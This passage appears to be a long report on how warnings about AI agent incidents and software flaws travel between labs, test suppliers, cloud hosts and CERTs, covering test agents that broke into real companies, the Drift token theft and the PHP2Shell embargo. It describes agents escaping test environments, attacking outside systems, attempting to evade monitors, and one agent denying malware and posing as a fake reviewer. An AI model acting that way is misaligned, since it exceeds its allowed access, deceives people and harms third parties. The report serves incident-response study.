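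In the statement these outlets quoted, Meta did not say when it learned of the break-in or who told it. Meta almost certainly did not first learn of it from the press, because the people who spoke to Mann already knew which model and testing company were involved. Anthropic's July 30 post named Irregular, so it could have prompted Meta to ask. But if Irregular's September statement is accurate, Meta had heard from Irregular by the end of July, at most about two days after OpenAI did. That is the most likely sequence, though it rests on one sentence from Irregular, which has a reputation to protect.

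Google knew for about seven weeks before it said anything in public. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google was notified at the end of July. Google's reasons for staying quiet, according to the Wall Street Journal account quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), were that its model had harmed nobody and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. As for the victims, "We ensured the three entities were made aware," Google's vice president of security engineering said in a statement carried by Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

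For those three companies, private notice was what mattered. Google's silence probably did other labs little harm either, since three of them had already published the same fault. But if OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept the Hugging Face break-in private, nothing would have prompted Anthropic to search, and its victims might still not know.

### What a shared supplier changes

The later warnings spread quickly because the labs shared a supplier. After Anthropic called Irregular, the news apparently reached three more labs within days, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face had taken nine days to connect their investigations. Irregular also ran the test environment, so it could stop the problem itself, and it disabled the affected test.

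The drawback is that everything then depends on the supplier. Irregular's customers compete with one another and pay it for discreet work, so it has commercial reasons to say as little as possible. In early August it declined to tell reporters whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. If its September statement is right, it had already informed Google by then. In its own post later in August, Irregular first wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", though Google had made none. Further down, it referred to "some of the relevant parties", which is more accurate. A company trying to explain a strange login in May would have had no reason to ask Google about it.

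Irregular also described the problem more narrowly than Anthropic did, attributing it to a single test scenario in which its engineers had invented a company whose name turned out to match a real web domain. Anthropic reported that its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The number of faulty scenarios affects who needs a warning. If there was only one, Irregular had to check the customers who used it, but if several had open internet connections, it had to check much more.

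Nobody has published a count of the victims. The labs' figures add up to eight, but Irregular writes that models belonging to several customers attacked the same real domain, so some labs may be counting the same organization. The owner of that website could have received several notices, each describing part of what happened, or a lab might not have notified the owner because it assumed someone else had. Irregular states that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified" without specifying who notified them, and OpenAI's wording is just as vague. Only Irregular could see that several labs had the same victim and describe the whole incident in one notice.

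The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar accident the same week and handled parts of it better. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in 19 cases they took actions outside the bounds of the test. The test began on July 25. Monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told The Record that it had notified the people and platforms affected, and it published the number of cases, the models involved and the times of detection. But it was slower than Irregular to alert a lab. OpenAI, whose model was responsible for two of the cases, heard on August 3, six days after detection. The delay probably mattered less because the institute had already stopped the agents.

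In one of the institute's cases, as Willison recounts from its report, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. A bystander there noticed and wrote that the contribution contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found no problem. The attempt failed, but anyone who receives a warning about an agent may also have to assess a fluent denial from the agent and support from fake reviewers it has created.

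OpenAI said it would set clearer rules for incident notices and escalation in outside testing, and Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. Neither published proposal includes a deadline for telling every customer who used a faulty test, or a rule for which company contacts a victim that several labs have hit. Companies could settle both points in a contract before the next test starts.

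### Tens of thousands of episodes

Anthropic had six runs to deal with after its July search. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. The episodes included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitors.

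The figure comes from unnamed sources. It includes failed attempts and some episodes from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, so it is not a count of break-ins. Most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. Labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a rare behavior produces many episodes. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not solve any other way.

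Someone still has to find the serious cases. Reviewing 20,000 episodes at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year, so a lab has to decide what to read first. Starting with the model's worst behavior is not the best way to find cases that require warning outsiders. If an agent tries to disable its monitor inside a sealed test, that should alarm the lab's own researchers, but they would have no outsider to warn. Google's model behaved comparatively well by stopping when it recognized a real company, but three companies still needed to know how it had gotten in.

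A better first question is whether the agent touched anything belonging to somebody else. For sealed tests, investigators can answer it from network records without judging the model's intentions. The question is harder for agents allowed to browse the web, since nearly everything they do touches other people's systems. In October, sources told The New York Times that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, none of which were processed. The department might want to know about this, but if labs sent a notice for every such episode, recipients would soon stop reading them.

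OpenAI's August rules aim to catch agents while they are misbehaving, which would save the lab from having to search for the misbehavior later. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, summarizes *Fortune*'s reporting on an incident on September 20, when an agent found a way out of its test environment. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the training run. Under the August rules, they should have paused it within about an hour if the alert was severe and nobody could dismiss it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that week.

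A lab may be unable to tell the people affected even when it knows exactly what happened. Parekh also reports that OpenAI said it could not notify the users whose images its agents had posted online.

Possible victims can do some of the searching themselves if labs publish enough detail. After reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites. In early October it confirmed that the agents had edited its wikis, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent heavy traffic. Wikimedia has the logs and staff for this work, and it knew roughly what to look for. Anthropic's October post on its agents' activity did not name the websites they had targeted, so a small organization reading it would have had little reason to check.

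## A hijacked chat agent in 2025, and what cloud hosts can do

OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their own agents once they knew what they were doing. When an outsider hijacks an AI product, the platform it connects to may be best placed to cut it off. In August 2025, a thief used access belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records. Salesforce could shut Drift out of all those accounts at once.

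Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. A company that connects Drift to its Salesforce account gives it a token, a string of characters that lets one program use another without a password. Anyone with the token has the same access until it expires or somebody cancels it. Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations the theft might have affected.

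The chat agent probably behaved normally throughout. The thief used the stolen tokens directly with ordinary data-copying scripts, so anyone reading the agent's conversations would have seen nothing wrong. The evidence was in Salesforce's records of who had requested which data.

### How the theft came to light

Most of the dates below come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a public warning from Google. Salesloft disclosed the earlier break-in in September.

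| Date (2025) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder gets into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code, and explores Salesloft's and Drift's systems | Apparently nobody |
| August 8 to at least August 18 | The thief copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts | Unclear |
| August 9 | The thief gets into a very small number of Google email accounts connected to Drift | Apparently nobody until late August |
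| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's tokens; Salesforce removes Drift from its app store; Salesloft posts an alert | Both companies, and customers who saw the alert |
| August 26 | Google publishes a detailed warning | The public |
| August 28 | Google reports that the theft went beyond Salesforce and cancels the email tokens | The public |
| September 7 | Salesforce reconnects with Salesloft's software | The public |

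It is unclear who first noticed the breach. Salesloft said in its August 20 alert, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*, that it had detected a security issue and "proactively revoked connections between Drift and Salesforce". It may have found the issue through its own monitoring, or been alerted by Salesforce or a customer. The security company Field Effect writes that Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19, a date the other accounts do not give.

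The tokens stopped working 12 days after the first known theft. The thief may have finished by then, since the last activity Google describes was on August 18 or soon after.

The break-in could have been noticed much earlier. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found that it took place between March and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder had downloaded code and added a guest user to Salesloft's GitHub account. CyberScoop quotes Salesloft as saying that the intruder then got into the Amazon cloud account where Drift ran and took the tokens from there. The guest user was easy to miss, but anyone who had spotted it in June would have had weeks to replace the tokens before the thief used them.

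Customers learned what had happened in stages. On August 20, Salesloft alerted them that a connection had been cut, then said little more until Google published a warning six days later. Google listed the internet addresses and program names the thief had used, so that customers could search their own records. Google also said that it, Salesforce and Salesloft had notified the affected organizations, but didn't say when. The six-day wait put customers who had received no private notice at risk, because the thief was searching the copied data for passwords and cloud access keys that would still work after the Drift connection had closed.

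Salesloft had also falsely reassured some customers. Based on the evidence it had at the time, it said that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, and Google repeated this in its first warning. Two days later, Google advised all Drift customers to treat any token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Companies that had read the first warning and moved on to other work needed a second one more urgently than companies that had never heard of the problem.

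### One switch for hundreds of customers

Salesforce could act faster than its customers because every stolen token had to pass its login check. It could cancel all the tokens without first identifying the victims or persuading anyone that the danger was real. Otherwise, each of several hundred companies would have had to read the alert, find the employee who managed Drift and get permission to disconnect it. In some companies, the sales department had probably installed Drift with little involvement from the security team.

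This also broke Drift's connection for everyone, including companies the thief had never touched. Salesforce later disabled its connections with all of Salesloft's products, and Salesloft temporarily took Drift offline to improve its security. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce restored the connection to Salesloft on September 7. Most businesses can put up with losing a sales tool for days or weeks, but the same decision would be much harder if the agent were scheduling repairs at a water utility.

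A platform is also limited to acting on its own accounts. Salesforce could not cancel tokens for Google's email service, and Google cancelled those only after its investigation had reached them, eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working. Only Salesloft knew every service Drift connected to. With hindsight, it should have told all of them on August 20 to stop accepting Drift's tokens, but that would have been a drastic step on the evidence available, which pointed only to Salesforce.

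Canceling the tokens left customers with a good deal to do. Larsen and colleagues told them to:

- list every service connected to their Drift account, and replace the tokens and keys for each
- search their Salesforce records for passwords and cloud keys that employees or clients had typed in, and replace those too
- check their logs for the thief's addresses
- ask Salesforce support for the exact queries the thief had run.

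No platform could have done the second job for customers, because only the customer knows which systems a password opens. Some of those systems belonged to other companies. According to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, most affected companies searched the exposed data and notified clients whose secrets they found in old support tickets. A client of a Salesloft customer might therefore have been in danger without having heard of Drift, and it could be warned only after two other companies had finished their own work.

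### What a cloud host can see

Salesforce had unusually good records because it ran the software and logged individual queries. Many cloud hosts know much less. A company that rents out plain machines can see who opened the account, how they pay, which addresses their machines exchange traffic with and how hard the processors are working. It usually cannot see what the machines are working on, and encryption hides the contents of most traffic. A customer who runs AI chips at full capacity for a month might be training a model, serving one to the public or running a stolen one, and the resource use could look much the same in each case.

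Hosts could monitor rented machines more closely, but customers would object. Companies put medical records and trade secrets on those machines on the understanding that the host will leave them alone. Hosts are also one step further from users than the businesses that deploy AI models, and even those businesses have trouble monitoring everything. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers may be unable to monitor the material users give a model, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns.

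A host's alarms are therefore best at catching problems visible in accounts and traffic, such as a stolen payment card or a machine that suddenly contacts thousands of unfamiliar addresses. An agent quietly using a valid password would look like any other customer, so somebody outside, usually the victim, has to report it.

### From an abuse report to a suspension

Cloud hosts accept such complaints, called abuse reports, through a web form or a published email address. The reporter supplies the internet address the attack came from, the exact time and some log entries. The time matters because a host may give the same address to a different customer an hour later. Staff match the address and time to an account, judge whether the evidence is sound and normally forward the complaint to the customer.

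Asking the customer first is reasonable, because the customer is often a victim too, but it is slow. Amazon Web Services asks customers to answer an abuse notice within 24 hours and may restrict their machines if they do not. Google Cloud's standard terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, its agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level control across several groups of them in less than 13 hours. A customer could have met either deadline and still acted too late to stop the agents from gaining that control.

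The standard terms allow hosts to act faster. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, permits immediate suspension when an account poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to any third party, which would cover most attacks by an agent. The delay is more likely to come from the abuse desk, where an employee has to find the urgent report among many complaints about spam.

A host also has choices between doing nothing and closing the account. Roughly in order of severity, it can:

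1. ask the customer for an explanation, with a deadline
2. throttle the machine, meaning limit the traffic or computing it can use, which slows an attack and does little harm to an innocent customer
3. block connections to the victim, or close a single public entry point, and leave the rest of the customer's service running
4. freeze the machine, so that it stops working but its contents survive
5. suspend the whole account and cancel its keys, so that nobody can start a replacement.

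In an emergency, the host can go straight to the third or fourth step. It should copy the logs and the disk before deleting anything, which takes some planning on platforms where programs run in containers that disappear when a task ends.

Preserved evidence made a large difference in both cases. The thief who stole data from Drift's customers deleted the records of the copying jobs, but Salesforce's underlying logs survived, so customers could find out what had been taken. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders saved the agents' files from an outside storage account before removing them, which is how they found the link to Hugging Face. If the storage service had received an abuse report a week earlier and wiped the account, it would have deprived the agents of something they were using, but it would also have destroyed the best clue to whose agents they were.

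### Confidentiality, mistakes and missing hosts

A host that knows which customer is involved may not be free to tell the victim. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what it can reveal. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, a host may give the contents of a customer's files to a government agency, but this exception does not extend to a private company such as a utility. The act is less strict about account records, such as names and connection times, though the host's own contract may promise to keep them private. The host can nearly always pass a message from the victim to the customer without revealing anything to the victim.

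Wrongful shutdowns are a more common worry. A false abuse report is a cheap way to knock a competitor offline, and an account that contains one hijacked program may also contain a hospital's appointment system. The host usually can't tell how much depends on an account. Partial measures such as blocking a single connection are attractive for this reason, and a host that has them ready can act on weaker evidence. (How sure anybody needs to be before acting on a warning is a question for infrastructure operators as well.)

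Attackers also spread their work across several services. Google's warning about Drift listed 20 internet addresses: one belonged to Amazon, one to the cloud host DigitalOcean, and 18 to Tor, a volunteer network that hides where traffic comes from. Amazon and DigitalOcean could each have looked up the account behind its address, but nobody could have done so for the Tor addresses. OpenAI's agents used accounts to relay traffic and store files, and also sent results through public text-sharing and screenshot sites, so each company saw only part of the activity.

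Sometimes there is no cloud host to warn, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and run it at home or in an office, as Hugging Face did with a Chinese model to investigate the break-in. If an agent running that way misbehaved, a warning could go only to its owner or the companies that carried its traffic.

### Modal in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into an application on Modal, a New York cloud host. The application would run any program a visitor sent it, and its owner had left it open to the internet without a password. The agents used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, they were running code in it by the morning of July 9, two days before the first breach of Hugging Face. By that evening they controlled it well enough to pass traffic through it.

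Modal said publicly that its platform was not compromised, that the agents stayed inside the customer's own container, and that no other customer was affected. OpenAI's report matches this account. But this made little difference to Hugging Face, which was being attacked from a machine on Modal's platform.

Modal would have had difficulty spotting the agents because the application was meant to let strangers run unfamiliar code, which is normally a sign of trouble. The outgoing traffic was a better clue. On July 12 the agents connected the application to Hugging Face's private company network, which a tool for testing code has no obvious reason to join. Hugging Face might have recognized that connection at once, but Modal would have needed to monitor where the customer's traffic went and know that the customer had no legitimate reason to connect to that network.

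Nobody has published who told Modal about the problem, or when. Modal knew by July 28, when its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the customer's involvement to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). That was 19 days after the agents first used the application and 15 days after Hugging Face had cut them off. Modal may well have known much earlier. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) credits Reuters with first reporting Modal's part, and notes that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had named Modal in the accounts they had just published.

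Hugging Face is the most likely source of the warning. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, in which the company reports recovering some of the agents' logs from the outside application while working to stop the intrusion. It therefore knew about the application by around July 13 and had good reason to want it closed. But the quoted passage mentions no contact with Modal. Modal or its customer could have handed over the logs, or Hugging Face could have fetched them through the same unsecured access the agents had used.

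OpenAI is the other party that may have alerted Modal, since it was notifying the owners of other affected services in late July. Its technical report describes what the agents did on Modal and quotes Modal's statement, but gives no date for any alert to Modal.

One reason for the gap may be that Modal would not have been counted as a victim. On July 16 Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly, but it did so in a passage about whether partner or customer data had been exposed, and Modal had lost no data. Standard breach notices are designed for people harmed by an attack, not for companies that could help stop one, as Modal could.

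Modal was also the only company that could reach the application's owner, since it could have looked up the account and forwarded a message in minutes. The application carried the name of CyberGym, a hacking test developed at the University of California, Berkeley, but a warning sent to the university's researchers would have gone to the wrong people. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Jingxuan He, one of those researchers, said he did not know who had set it up. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) records that on July 30, more than two weeks after the attack, Hugging Face corrected its own description of the incident to say that an unknown third party had deployed the application.

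Modal's connection records might have been even more useful than its power to shut the application down. During the week after the break-in, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The agents reached the internet through an OpenAI server, so Modal's records may have shown traffic arriving from OpenAI's network. If they did, and Hugging Face had asked Modal about them on July 13, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI a week before the two companies made the connection. Asking would have been worthwhile even though the trail might have stopped at one of the other services the agents used to route some of their traffic.

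Dubach recommends that anyone running a risky test have "a tested way to contact an affected third party", and that each party keep logs that let the others reconstruct events. Cloud hosts belong on the tester's contact list even when nobody has broken into them.

### Identification and incident rules

Government rules for cloud hosts have mostly focused on identifying customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Hosts would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one from 2021 about customer identification and one from 2023 about AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, while the rule was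 still a proposal, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement on AI training.

Identity checks would have done little in Modal's case, because the customer was an ordinary account holder with a badly secured application and the agents never opened an account with Modal. Checks would be more useful against someone renting machines to run stolen model weights, or against the Drift thief, if the thief had rented the machines at Amazon and DigitalOcean rather than hijacking someone else's. Even then, a verified name mainly helps investigators afterwards. To pass on a warning at night, a host needs a phone number the customer will answer, and the Commerce Department did not write its proposal with that in mind.

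The European Union has gone further on incidents. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud hosts above a certain size to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month after that. Hosts must also tell users facing a significant threat what they can do about it.

These duties fit a case like Drift better than one like Modal's. Salesloft's customers were users of the breached service, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came from a machine on Modal's platform. A host in Modal's position could argue that its own service had suffered no incident. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosts to inform the police or courts promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A host that discovered a customer's agent inside a water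 utility's controls might have to call the police, but the rule does not require it to warn the utility.

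## How computer emergency response teams pass on warnings

Computer security specialists sent warnings between organizations long before any law required it. They began to organize this work after November 2, 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread from one Unix computer to the next. It installed itself on the same machines repeatedly until they could do little but run copies of it. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

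That night Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message "did not get through until it was too late", according to the federal appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991. Programmers at several universities had working fixes within about a day. But nobody had a list of whom to send them to, and many sites had disconnected from the network that would have carried the fixes. Within weeks DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first CERT, so that there would be one place to call.

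### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Most warnings that CERTs handle are about software flaws and follow coordinated disclosure, which keeps a flaw private until there is a fix.

1. Somebody finds a flaw and reports it to the maker, or to a CERT if the maker doesn't answer.
2. The maker checks it. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reminds developers that "a report is a claim, not a verdict", since many reports are duplicates or simply wrong. It also tells them to keep talking to the reporter, because people who hear nothing tend to get frustrated and publish.
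3. The maker or the CERT works out who else has the flaw. Programs borrow a lot of code from one another, so this can be a long list.
4. Everybody who knows agrees to an embargo, meaning that they keep quiet until a set date. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to reach the maker, whether or not a fix exists, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.
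5. The makers write and test a fix, and often give it to distributors early.
6. The flaw gets a public identifier, a CVE number (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same problem.
7. On the agreed date the makers publish the fix with an advisory, which lists the affected versions and what to do if installing the fix has to wait.

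One person can warn the maker of a flawed product, but warning everyone affected is much harder when hundreds of products share the flaw. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, found a weakness in the standard that protects Wi-Fi connections. In mid-July he wrote to the makers of the products he had tested, and their replies made clear that the flaw was in the standard itself, so nearly every Wi-Fi device was affected. Vanhoef then turned to the CERT Coordination Center, which sent a broad notice to makers on August 28, seven weeks before the public learned of the flaw on October 16.

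The center had contacts at companies that Vanhoef had never dealt with, and it could hold them all to one date for publishing their fixes. A common date matters because the first company to publish a fix shows attackers where to look in the others' products. Vanhoef had let the OpenBSD project install its fix quietly before the others, and later called this a bad decision for that reason.

### Experiments on whether warnings work

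An advisory helps only if the people who run the software act on it. Several research groups have tested whether writing to them directly makes a difference.

The most encouraging result comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let strangers read passwords and keys out of a server's memory. It became public on April 7, 2014. About three weeks later, when the first rush to install the fix had slowed, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) describes their experiment on about 150,000 of these servers. They looked up the contacts for each network, split the contacts at random into two groups, and emailed one group more than a week before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the servers in the first group had the fix, compared with 26.8% in the group that hadn't yet been emailed.

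A plain email from university researchers raised the rate of patching by nearly half, but six in ten servers remained vulnerable after their operators had been notified, even though the flaw was widely known.

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li and colleagues (2016) tested which kind of warning works best. They wrote to thousands of organizations about three problems, including industrial control equipment that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied how much the message explained and whether it went to the network's registered contact, the national CERT or the US government's CERT. Writing directly to the registered contact worked best, provided the email itself contained the full explanation instead of linking to a website. An additional 11% of those contacts acted, compared with a control group that got no message. Most did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only some of their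 machines, and reminders made no difference.

In the experiment, warning owners directly worked better than going through CERTs, probably because a national CERT that receives a list of vulnerable addresses has to find the owners itself, and the warning can get lost at each extra handover. But the owners in the experiment were fairly easy to look up, so it is weaker evidence about cases like the Wi-Fi flaw, where the hard part was finding out who should be told.

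*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock and colleagues, 2016), a study of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites, found that the main obstacle was getting warnings to the right people. The researchers sent reports to standard mailbox names, the contacts in domain registries, hosting companies, and go-betweens such as CERTs. Only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8%, reached the right people. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still vulnerable, only slightly better than in a control group.

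In 2018, Stock and a partly different team tried again with more than 24,000 domains, adding phone calls and social media. Neither looked more promising than email. Spam filters stopped some messages, and some recipients did not trust those that arrived.

The evidence that warnings work better when they come from a well-known sender is weak. Çetin and colleagues (2016) sent reports about hacked websites under the names of an individual researcher, a university and an established anti-malware organization. Detailed reports increased the number of sites cleaned up, but the sender's reputation made no measurable difference. These results may not apply to emergencies.

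A website owner who cleans a site because of a false warning loses little, but a utility that shuts down its pump software because of a warning from a stranger could lose a lot.

A lab that might need to warn a utility should find a working contact in advance, put the evidence in the message, and not assume an emailed warning has been received until somebody replies.

### OpenAI's reports to JFrog

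Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one finder reports to one software maker. In July 2026 OpenAI reported flaws to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the program that OpenAI's agents broke into on their way to Hugging Face. OpenAI already had a policy for such reports. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* covers flaws that its staff find in outside software they use internally.

OpenAI sent its first report on July 6, the day after responders discovered that somebody had taken over the server, but agents had been exploiting the flaw since June 26. They had used a different flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet by May 26, and OpenAI mentions no report to JFrog about that flaw in the 41 days before July 6.

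The July 6 report didn't stop the agents either. Two days later they were using another unknown flaw in the same program. Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws as people find them, and the agents were finding them first. More reports followed, and JFrog and OpenAI worked together to reproduce the problems and test the fixes. Willison (2026) noted that by July 28 the release notes for the repaired version listed eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI staff.

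JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (July 27, 2026) says that JFrog applied the fix to the copies it hosts and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade, but doesn't give the date of that notice. In an August update, JFrog said OpenAI was running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event and called this "the new bar," but didn't say which event it meant. OpenAI was working directly with JFrog's engineers, so other customers probably waited longer.

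Keeping the flaws private in the meantime was reasonable, since the only reported attackers were OpenAI's own agents. But JFrog could repair only Artifactory, and a flaw report would not have led anyone to warn Hugging Face that agents capable of finding such flaws were active.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Nearly 100 companies and projects were preparing for the release when the news got out.

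A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team had several possible fixes, all with drawbacks, and no proof that an attacker could use the flaw. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls this "a structural failure".

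The team changed their minds after Calif, a security company auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, asked for an urgent meeting and showed them a working attack. Barnes (2026) recounts in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that everyone agreed the problem was real once they had seen it.

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying flaw |
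| August 24 | Wiz, a cloud security company, reports another way to exploit it |
| September 25 | Developers submit a fix for review |
| October 16 | Chainguard, which distributes secured versions of open-source software, finds the flaw after a tip |
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit it |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers start circulating online |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed versions |
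| October 21, 14:00 | PHP publishes the fix and the advisories |

The PHP fix took 71 days from the first reports to release. The CERT Coordination Center's usual 45-day disclosure deadline would have fallen on September 25, just as the fix went in for review. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) attributes part of the delay to the size of the fix, which touched 390 files.

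Distribution also took a lot of work. The PHP project publishes source code, but most servers get PHP from distributors such as Debian or Red Hat, each of which has to prepare its own version. Firewall companies needed time to write rules to protect sites that were slow to update. The PHP team had no direct contacts at some of the large cloud hosts, so two of the finders, OpenAI and Wiz, took on the coordinator's role and approached those hosts themselves.

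The leak began with a post on the forum Hacker News. The user responsible later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved its release up from October 22 to October 21.

People now knew that PHP had a serious problem, but most of the advice circulating was poor. Daubois found that the most repeated tip, switching off a particular setting, helped only with the less serious flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois had read included the stopgap that PHP's advisory listed first for the more serious one.

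The EU's CERT and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued emergency advisories before the fix was out, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. They told organizations to get ready to update at once, and the EU's CERT suggested taking exposed applications off the public internet if that wasn't possible. The advisories were useful because recipients could follow them without understanding the flaw, and because they came from bodies that system administrators already knew.

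Many recipients still had trouble acting on the warning. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21.

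### Who may end an embargo

Chainguard published its fixed versions more than six hours before everybody else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other security companies in the group had confirmed attacks in the wild, and that the rules allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard told the group. Barnes (2026) sides with the foundation in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, arguing that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe is worthless.

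Barnes is probably right about the six hours. A published fix shows attackers the flaw, and AI tools have made it much faster to turn a fix into an attack. Chainguard's head start therefore put other people's users at risk. PHP had also reserved the right to release early if attacks appeared, and it was better placed than Chainguard to judge when to do so.

Lorenc's stronger argument is that an embargo works only until outsiders find the flaw themselves, and 71 days is a long time to keep it secret if an AI model can find it overnight. Chainguard found this flaw in one evening by giving a model a basic prompt to look for serious problems in PHP. A tip that something was coming had narrowed its search, but Calif and OpenAI also reported the flaw independently on the same day.

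The damage seems to have been limited. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the release, but SC Media UK wrote on October 26 that the only known successful attacks were against a researcher's decoy servers. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. It's hard to tell, because the week would also have been quiet if the warnings had worked. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix. Anyone who had updated in October needed a second warning, as Drift's customers had.

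### Where AI fits the routine and where it doesn't

Coordinated disclosure works well for some AI problems, such as those that one company can fix for all its users. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an email could trick Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, into leaking its user's data. They told Microsoft privately. Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory with a CVE number in June 2025.

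Dangerous behavior by a model is often harder to trace and describe. Suppose the water utility's maintenance assistant sometimes switches off alarms to shorten its list of tickets. The cause could be the lab's model, the software company's instructions, or the combination, so it isn't obvious who the maker is. The model's version number alone would not describe the problem, because the same model might behave well with other instructions.

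Checking the report is also harder, since the behavior may not appear every time. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, attempted to escape in 1.5% of runs of one test. If a lab repeated a task 50 times to check a report of behavior that rare, it would have a 47% chance of never seeing it (0.985⁵⁰). It would need about 200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a busy engineer could understandably make the mistake of closing the report after ten.

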